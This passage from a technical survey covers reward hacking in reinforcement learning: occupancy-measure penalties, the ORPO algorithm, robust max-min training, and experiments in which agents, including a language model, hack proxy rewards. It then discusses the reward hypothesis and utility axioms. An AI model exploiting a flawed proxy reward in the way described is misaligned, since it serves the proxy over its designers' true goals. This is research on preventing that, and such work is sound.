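With $\lambda=0.6$ the only optimum is $p=\tfrac12$, and no fixed reward has that policy as its only optimum. With $\lambda=0.4$ the best policy always goes left. Along any straight line from $d_{\text{ref}}$, the proxy return and the penalty both change in proportion to the distance from $d_{\text{ref}}$. Apart from ties, the optimum is therefore either $d_{\text{ref}}$ itself or a point on the boundary of the polytope. Without the square root in the penalty, the optimum would move gradually as $\lambda$ changes.

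### A lower bound on the true improvement

Laidlaw and colleagues call $\tilde R$ a correlated proxy if its correlation $\rho$ with the true reward is positive over the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount elsewhere. Reward hacking then means that a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the reference policy. Requiring a positive correlation excludes proxies that were never sensible, such as the true reward with its sign reversed.

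Let $g$ be a policy's gain in proxy return over the reference policy, and $G$ its gain in true return. Each is measured in standard deviations of its reward under $d_{\text{ref}}$. For every policy that visits only state-action pairs the reference policy also visits, the theorem states that

$$G\ \ge\ \frac1\rho\Big(g-\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2(d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})}\Big).$$

The proof has three steps:

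1. Rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under $d_{\text{ref}}$, and subtract $\rho$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder has mean 0 and variance $1-\rho^2$.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving from $d_{\text{ref}}$ to $d$ can raise the average of this remainder by at most $\sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\chi^2}$.
3. That average is $g-\rho G$ under the new policy. Rearranging gives the bound.

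Suppose $\rho=0.8$ and the proxy return rises by one standard deviation. If $\chi^2=1$, the true return rises by at least 0.5 standard deviations. If $\chi^2=4$, the lower bound is −0.25, so the policy may be worse than the reference policy.

Maximising the bound is the same as maximising $F$ with $\lambda=\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, where $\tilde\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the proxy. The bound is positive only if $g/\sqrt{\chi^2}$ exceeds $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$. The ratio is at most 1, and it must exceed 0.44 when $\rho=0.9$ and 0.87 when $\rho=0.5$. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that for any $\rho$ between 0 and 1, there is an environment where some policy improves both rewards but the bound is never positive.

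Their algorithm, Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO), is a policy gradient method with a shadow reward. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy and the reference policy, and collect their visits.
2. Train a discriminator on the two sets of visits, as in adversarial imitation. If trained to the optimum, its output is $\log\big(d(s,a)/d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)$.
3. Estimate $\chi^2$ from these outputs, and subtract $\dfrac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\dfrac{d(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$ from each proxy reward.
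4. Update the policy with PPO.

### Penalising actions alone

The usual penalty in language-model training is the KL divergence between the action probabilities of the two policies, averaged over the states that the new policy visits. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it the most common remedy for flawed learned rewards. Its relation to the occupancy measure follows from writing $d(s,a)=d(s)\,\pi(a|s)$:

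$$\mathrm{KL}\big(d(s,a)\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(d(s)\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}}(s)\big)+\sum_s d(s)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|s)\big).$$

The usual penalty is the last term. It leaves out the change in the states visited.

The occupancy measure can change a lot even when the action probabilities change little. Suppose an agent gives a patient two doses of insulin, and the patient is in danger only if both are too low. The reference policy gives too low a dose 10% of the time and the new policy 20%, independently at each step. The chance of danger rises from 1% to 4%, although the KL divergence between the policies' action distributions is only 0.044 at each step.

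Longer runs make the effect stronger. Suppose an agent starts in a safe room, leaves with probability 1% at each step, and never returns. If the new policy raises that probability to 2% and the discount is 0.99, the share of time outside rises from 50% to 66%. The action penalty is 0.0013, while the divergence between the state occupancies is 0.057. As the discount approaches 1 and the leaving probabilities shrink in proportion, the action penalty goes to zero, but the share outside still rises from a half to two-thirds. Laidlaw and colleagues use a similar environment to prove that almost no penalty on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement, however the designer scales it.

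Two policies can also choose very different actions and still have the same state occupancies. Suppose two doors lead to the same hall, where the agent spends its second step. The reference policy uses the first door 99% of the time, and the new policy uses the second door 99% of the time. The KL divergence between their actions at the first step is 4.5, but their state occupancies are identical. If rewards depend only on the state, this change is harmless, and the theorem holds with state occupancies in place of state-action occupancies.

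For a chatbot that gives one answer to each prompt, the two kinds of penalty are equal. The prompt is the state, and training doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the state term is zero. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) notes the same equality for KL and adds that the penalty limits how far the model moves but not in which direction.

Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to differ once language models are trained over many turns or with tools. Whether they do depends on what counts as a state. If the state is the whole transcript, including the tools' outputs, the probabilities of those outputs cancel in the ratio $d/d_{\text{ref}}$, so the two KL penalties stay proportional. They are no longer proportional if the state is something that many transcripts can produce, such as the contents of a disk.

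### Five environments

Besides traffic, Laidlaw and colleagues tested four tasks:

- **Pandemic:** The agent sets lockdown levels, and the proxy omits their political cost.
- **Glucose:** The agent gives insulin to a simulated diabetic. The true reward measures health risk, but the proxy gives priority to the cost of the insulin.
- **Gridworld:** A robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy pays extra for standing in a sprinkler, from where all the tomatoes look watered.
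- **Language model:** A model with 1.4 billion parameters is trained on a reward model with 70 million. A reward model with 8 billion serves as the true reward.

The table gives the median true return over five random seeds, with the best coefficient for each penalty:

| Environment | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | $\chi^2$ on state-action occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
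| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |

Without a penalty, the agent hacked the proxy reward in every environment. In the traffic and glucose tasks, the occupancy penalty closed about 85% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward, but in the pandemic task it closed only 11%. The action penalty achieved almost nothing in the pandemic and glucose tasks. Penalising state occupancy alone worked best in the pandemic task (−10.24, with KL), but did slightly worse than penalising actions in the traffic task.

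The language-model experiment compares only KL and $\chi^2$ penalties, because penalising the action distribution is equivalent to penalising the occupancy measure there. If a response becomes 1,000 times as likely as under the reference model, the KL penalty on it grows with $\log 1000\approx6.9$, and the $\chi^2$ penalty grows with 1,000. GPT-4o-mini compared the trained models' answers with the reference model's. With $\chi^2$, the trained models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons in all five seeds. With KL, the median was 51.5%, but in one seed the model hacked the proxy and won only 12%. Laidlaw and colleagues did not train on the "true" reward model because enough optimisation could hack it too.

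These figures overstate how well all the penalties would work in practice, because the researchers chose each coefficient by its true return, which a designer can't observe. In traffic, halving the coefficient of the occupancy penalty from 0.00002 to 0.00001 lowered the median return from −1,350 to −54,350. The best coefficient in traffic, glucose and the gridworld was a fifth of the proxy's standard deviation, which matches the theorem's coefficient only if $\rho$ is about 0.98.

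### Training against the worst plausible reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, treat the true reward as an opponent's choice. The opponent may pick any reward that has correlation $\rho$ with the proxy under the reference policy, and the agent maximises its return under the worst one:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{R\in\mathcal R_\rho}\ R\cdot d_\pi.$$

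A minimum of linear functions is concave, so this is again convex reinforcement learning, with the opponent as the reward player.

The opponent's problem has an exact solution. After rescaling, any permitted reward is $\rho$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ times a part uncorrelated with it, and the opponent controls only the second part. The policy's relative departure, $d/d_{\text{ref}}-1$, also splits in two. One part is $g$ times the proxy, and the rest has squared length $\chi^2-g^2$. The worst reward sets the uncorrelated part directly against that rest, which gives

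$$\min G=\rho\,g-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

For $\rho=0.8$ and $g=1$, the exact bound is 0.8 when $\chi^2=1$ and −0.24 when $\chi^2=4$, compared with 0.5 and −0.25 from the earlier bound. Both bounds are positive for exactly the same policies, so the exact one doesn't certify any additional policy as better than the reference, but it can rank policies differently.

An unrestricted opponent may choose absurd rewards. In the linear variant, the reward must be a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the distance between cars, with nonnegative weights. The opponent's weights then show which features a policy neglects. (To get a simple solution, Liu and colleagues first replace the features with uncorrelated combinations of them and require nonnegative weights on those, which is not the same condition.)

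In experiments on the same five tasks, the max-min method had the best worst-case return, and the linear variant had the best worst-case return over linear rewards, as expected, since each was trained for that score. On true return, they were only competitive with ORPO. A more independent test sampled 1,000 feature weightings at each of several correlations in the traffic and pandemic tasks. The max-min policy had the highest average return and the lowest variance over a wide range of correlations, although it was trained at only one. The linear variant was best at some correlations, but lost its advantage when the true reward contained features missing in training.

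### What the designer still has to know

All of this depends on a decent reference policy. If an improvement requires visiting states that the reference policy never visits, the penalty is infinite and the theorem doesn't apply. In the gridworld, the reference policy came from training on the true reward and then adding 10% random actions, but a designer rarely has the true reward to train on.

Even with a safe reference policy, a suitable penalty weight may not exist. Suppose a good policy gains 2 in proxy return at a divergence of 1, and a hack gains 10 at a divergence of 4. The weight must be below 2 for the good policy to beat the reference policy, but above 2.67 for it to beat the hack. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched for suitable weights in small gridworlds, using ten seeds for each setting. With a KL penalty on occupancy,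 it found no suitable weight in any seed for two of the four environments.

The correlation $\rho$ is also unknown, because computing it requires the true reward. If the proxy was learned from human ratings, its error on new ratings of the reference policy's behaviour can help estimate $\rho$. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that if the mean squared error is at most 10% of the true reward's variance, then $\rho$ is at least 0.9. Liu and colleagues instead tried nine values of $\rho$ and kept the one with the best worst-case return. But for any fixed policy that beats the reference on the proxy, the worst-case return rises with the assumed $\rho$, so scores at different values aren't comparable. They acknowledge that it is unclear which worst case is meaningful.

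Finally, the penalty depends on an accurate estimate of the ratio $d/d_{\text{ref}}$. Laidlaw and colleagues found their discriminator accurate when they checked it on the glucose task. In traffic, however, Liu and colleagues found that the loss of ORPO's discriminator stayed near 1.4, about the same as for random guessing ($2\log2\approx1.39$). More training brought the loss below 0.2, and ORPO then spent much less time in states that the reference policy never visits. The extra training raised the total time from 5 to 10 hours in traffic and from 7 to 37 hours in glucose. Liu and colleagues also prove that the error of the estimated ratio shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ samples, so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The proof assumes that the ratio is bounded, so it doesn't cover states that the reference policy never visits, where hacking is most likely.

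## Does a changing reward show that scalar reward is enough?

No fixed reward expresses the occupancy penalty against reward hacking, yet ORPO optimises it with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, by recomputing the reward as the policy changes. Frank-Wolfe and the game between a policy player and a reward player use the same technique. Zahavy and colleagues titled their paper on the game *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, and "reward is enough" is also the name of a much-debated thesis about intelligence. Whether the technique supports that thesis, or the older claim behind it, depends on their exact content.

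### Two claims about reward

In 2004 Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can express every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward signal that the agent receives.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, propose that abilities associated with intelligence, such as perception, language and social skill, arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that only wants to avoid hunger has to recognise nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals. The choice of reward may matter little. Even an agent that gets a reward of 1 for each round pebble might learn about tides and found a company to collect more pebbles.

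*Reward is Enough*, which Sutton co-wrote, warns against confusing its claim with his reward hypothesis. If no reward can express a goal such as visiting every state equally often, Sutton's hypothesis fails, but an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles might still become intelligent. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* connects the two claims using John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Under that definition, if every goal can be expressed as a reward, solving reinforcement learning is sufficient for building AI.

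The thesis about intelligence is hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it vague to the point of being "almost meaningless", and *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022) argues that reward maximisation fails to explain most of the abilities on the list. Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about how fast an agent would learn. Results about occupancy measures are relevant mainly to Sutton's claim.

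### What the game vindicates

Because the policy player only maximises a scalar reward, Zahavy and colleagues conclude that any algorithm for ordinary reinforcement learning can serve as a subroutine for a convex problem. Even Q-learning works if it runs long enough on each reward, although they don't claim that this is efficient.

Silver and colleagues define an agent's environment as everything outside its decision-making part, and they let the environment's response depend on the whole history. It therefore seems that the reward player could be part of the environment, as a device that counts the agent's visits and computes the next reward.

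But then the agent must not treat the device like the rest of its environment. Silver and colleagues' agent maximises its total reward over time, while the policy player maximises only the reward currently in force. Suppose, as before, that the expert goes left 70% of the time and the reward per step is $1.8\,(0.7-\bar p)$ in the left room and the negative of that in the right room, where $\bar p$ is the share of earlier rounds in which the agent went left. An agent that keeps $\bar p$ at 0.7 matches the expert but earns nothing. An agent that keeps it at 0.6 earns 0.18 per step on the left and loses 0.18 per step on the right, for an average gain of 0.036 per step. No other constant share earns more. The second agent therefore earns more total reward than the first, even though it imitates the expert less accurately.

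The convergence theorem doesn't cover such an agent, because the agent's regret is high. Always going left would have earned 0.18 per step under the same sequence of rewards. So the reduction to scalar rewards works only if the agent ignores its own influence on future rewards.

### Where the goal is

Even when the reduction works, someone has to supply $F$ and compute its gradient from the agent's behaviour. In the imitation example, the final reward is zero in both rooms, and it would also be zero if the expert went left 20% of the time. The two goals differ only in the rule for recomputing the reward, and that rule comes from $F$.

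*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares rewards to the syntax of a language and preferences over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and two reward functions mean the same thing if they rank behaviour the same way. In these terms, none of the rewards in the game has the right meaning, because each ranks policies by a linear function of their occupancy measures. A sequence of such rewards can lead a learner to the right average, but only $F$ gives the intended ranking.

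The game therefore supports the claim that an agent built to maximise a scalar reward can be part of a system with a nonlinear goal, but not Sutton's claim that the goal itself is a sum of rewards.

### Does memory solve the problem?

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the reward should depend on the agent's history. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a general recipe. If $u(h)$ is the utility of a history $h$, then the reward for a new transition $t$ is

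$$r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h).$$

If the empty history has utility 0, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole run, because the intermediate terms cancel.

Suppose $u$ is the entropy of the visits recorded so far, and a run in the two-room example lasts ten steps. After the first step, the record contains only the start state, so its entropy is 0. Entering a room raises the entropy to 0.693, so the reward for that step is 0.693. The next step lowers the entropy to 0.637, giving a reward of −0.057, and the later rewards are also negative. The rewards sum to 0.325 whichever room the agent chose, so the agent has no reason to prefer $p=\tfrac12$.

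The recipe therefore produces the single-trial objective, $\mathbb E[F(\hat d)]$, and not $F(\mathbb E[\hat d])$.

The recipe is useful for goals that do concern a single run. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds a summary of past rewards to the state, so that standard algorithms keep their guarantees. A small summary of constant size was enough for every objective in that paper. For example, an agent maximising the largest single reward in a run needs to remember only the largest reward so far, and its new reward is any increase in that maximum.

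The record could also span several runs. An ordinary learner with memory can then learn that alternating between the rooms earns the maximum, 0.949, but this solution is a sequence of two policies rather than a single policy that visits the rooms evenly. The pooled record also ranks behaviour differently from $F(\mathbb E[\hat d])$. Choosing the room by an independent coin flip in each of two runs scores lower on the pooled record than alternating does, although both have the same expected occupancy measure.

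Alternating also requires a shared record, which identical agents don't have if they act at the same time without communicating. So memory and nonlinearity are different resources. Subramani and colleagues also found this when they compared reward machines with nonlinear objectives.

### The axioms behind a fixed reward

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out when someone's preferences amount to maximising an expected utility. The preferences are between lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, and they must satisfy four axioms:

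- **Completeness:** For any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** If $A$ is at least as good as $B$, and $B$ as $C$, then $A$ is at least as good as $C$.
- **Independence:** $A$ is at least as good as $B$ exactly when a mixture of $A$ and $C$ is at least as good as a mixture of $B$ and $C$ in the same proportions.
- **Continuity:** If $B$ ranks between $A$ and $C$, then some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$.

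If and only if all four hold, there is a utility function on outcomes whose expected value gives the same ranking.

Entropy in the two-room example satisfies three of them. It assigns each policy a number, which makes the ranking complete and transitive, and the number changes continuously with $p$. But it violates independence. "Always left" and "always right" tie at 0.325, so under independence, mixing each half and half with "always right" should preserve the tie. Mixing "always right" with itself leaves the entropy at 0.325, but mixing "always left" with "always right" gives $p=\tfrac12$ and an entropy of 0.949.

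*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* uses a small example to show that a limit on an expected total violates two axioms, independence and continuity. In a two-room version of the example, the left room gives a reward of 1, and the time spent there is limited to 0.6. The policy with $p=0.5$ is better than the one with $p=0.7$, which exceeds the limit. Mixing each equally with "always right" gives $p=0.25$ and $p=0.35$. Both are within the limit, so the second is now better because it earns more, and this reversal violates independence. Continuity fails because "always right" ranks between $p=0.6$ and "always left", but no mixture of those two ties with it. Every mixture within the limit is better than "always right", and every other mixture is worse.

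A utility over histories still need not be a sum of Markov rewards. For that, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* adds a fifth axiom, temporal $\gamma$-indifference. It requires that putting the same transition $t$ before two lotteries $A$ and $B$ multiply the difference in their value by a discount $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1. We can state this without mentioning values:

$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot A)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,B\ \sim\ \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}\,(t\cdot B)+\tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}\,A,$$

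where $\sim$ means "equally good". With $\gamma(t)=1$, someone who faces $A$ or $B$ with equal probability doesn't mind which of them $t$ precedes. The five axioms hold exactly when some Markov reward $r$ gives the utility

$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses a weaker condition, memorylessness, under which past events don't change the ranking of possible futures. This condition gives the same formula, except that the multiplier can be any positive number. A stronger condition, additivity, gives the plain sum of rewards.

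These results show that memory can remove a violation of the fifth axiom. The earlier task of using a different action in each of two states violates that axiom. The agent should prefer action 2 after action 1, and action 1 after action 2, so the first transition reverses its preference, which no discount between 0 and 1 can do. Adding the last action to the state removes the violation. But memory can't remove a violation of independence, because a utility that satisfies the first four axioms may already depend on the whole history.

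*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* seems to overlook this when it discusses an agent penalized for variance in its total reward. The agent may need to remember an earlier random reward in order to offset it, and the paper attributes the difficulty to the fifth axiom. Adding memory makes the best policy expressible, but the goal also violates independence. With a penalty weight of 1, a guaranteed total of 0 and an even chance of 0 or 2 both score 0, but a coin flip between these two options scores −0.25.

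Strict priority between two objectives violates only the continuity axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues build on Melvin Hausner's 1954 theorem, which shows that without continuity, utilities become lists of numbers compared in order of priority. The theorem doesn't cover entropy objectives, because it still assumes independence.

### Is it irrational to prefer the mixture?

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend independence by imagining a coin that has landed but that nobody has looked at. If it landed heads, you get $C$ whatever you choose. If it landed tails, you get whichever of $A$ and $B$ you chose. Your preference between $A$ and $B$ should therefore decide your choice.

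An agent that violates independence can also come to disagree with its own plans. Suppose that in half of all runs, the wind blows the agent into the left room before it can act. If it plans in advance, it should go right whenever it has the choice, so that its runs divide evenly between the rooms. But once it is at the start and no wind has blown, flipping a coin maximizes the entropy over what can still happen. If it does so, 75% of all its runs end on the left. To keep to the original plan, it has to account for the possibility that the wind could have blown, even though it didn't. Convex reinforcement learning in effect assumes that the agent commits to its plan, since $F$ scores the whole policy from the start.

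Fairness is a reason to prefer the mixture anyway. Suppose there is a patient in each of the two rooms, both equally ill, and a robot can treat only one. Treating either is equally good, but many people would rather flip a coin than pick one. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar case in 1967 to argue against applying independence to social choices.

The preference does satisfy independence if "treated after a fair draw" and "treated through favouritism" count as different outcomes, but the reward then has to depend on how the agent chose. This is possible if the coin flip is a visible event in the environment. But if the randomness is inside the policy, a fair run and an unfair one can contain exactly the same states and actions, in which case any reward based on the run is the same for both.

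In other cases there is no gamble, because the mixture is itself a definite outcome, such as "half of them go left" for the operator of a large fleet of cars. The operator's preferences can satisfy all four axioms with a utility over traffic patterns, and they violate the axioms only if we treat one car's run as the outcome. So a rational operator can have a goal that no fixed reward for each car's own run can express.

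Exploration is usually a means to something else. An agent that will later face tasks in both rooms has a reason to visit both, even if only the tasks give a reward. Silver and colleagues allow an agent to have an internal reward that differs from the designer's goal but serves it. Maximizing entropy can serve the goal in the same way, and an objective used only as a means doesn't have to satisfy axioms about rational preferences. This defence of the reward hypothesis doesn't extend to imitation or fair division, where the pattern of visits can be the goal itself.

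### Do real goals satisfy the axioms?

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out that anyone who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five axioms, whether or not they suit the goal. Completeness rules out the view that happiness and justice are incomparable. Independence rules out a common pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. The two decisions differ only in an 89% chance that both options share, which pays $1 million in the first and nothing in the second.

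*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* responds to evidence that people choose irrationally by separating their goals from their behaviour, so irrational choices may simply be mistakes. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan ask researchers to know what a reward rules out and to stay open to other ways of describing goals, but they don't propose abandoning rewards.

In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2025) argue that the goals of living things violate two of the axioms. They accept that a fixed formula can combine several drives into one number. But many bodily needs have lethal limits, so they work more like constraints than like quantities to maximise. An animal that gathers as much food as it can within a fixed limit on risk may do best by foraging half the time. This constrained problem violates independence for the same reason as the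 one with a limit on the left room.

The argument against completeness is weaker. Grass and grasshoppers occupy different niches, and neither is better than the other, so evolution provides no complete ranking of organisms. But that doesn't show that any organism has an incomplete goal. Convex reinforcement learning wouldn't help with incomplete goals anyway, because $F$ assigns every policy a number.

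### Several rewards instead of one

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) reply to Silver and colleagues that agents should receive a vector of rewards. Silver and colleagues had said that one reward can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighted sums can miss good compromises. Suppose three plans have returns of $(0.9,\,0)$, $(0,\,0.9)$ and $(0.4,\,0.4)$ on two objectives. For any weights that sum to 1, the third plan scores 0.4 and at least one of the others scores 0.45 or more, so the agent never chooses the third.

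As in the earlier taxi example, this argument depends on where one takes the average. The compromise is valuable to an agent that cares about each run, but choosing between the first two plans by coin flip gives higher expected returns on both objectives, $(0.45,\,0.45)$. If policies can randomise, every efficient trade-off between expected returns is optimal for some weights, though other trade-offs may tie with it.

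The two groups also disagree about which problem is more general. Silver and colleagues treat problems with several objectives as special cases, whose solutions rarely carry over to other problems. Vamplew and colleagues reply that a single reward is the special case, because it is a vector with one entry. Convex reinforcement learning gives each side some support. A linear $F$ is a special case of a general $F$, but an algorithm for the linear case can solve any problem with a concave $F$ if a second algorithm keeps changing its reward.

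Vamplew and colleagues' other objections apply even if some scalar reward could produce the right behaviour. Finding that reward may be harder than listing the objectives separately, and a single number hides the trade-offs from the people who have to review them. With separate objectives, an agent can report which trade-off it made, and people can change the trade-off without redesigning the whole system. However, someone still has to choose a rule for weighing the objectives against one another, which is as hard as choosing $F$.
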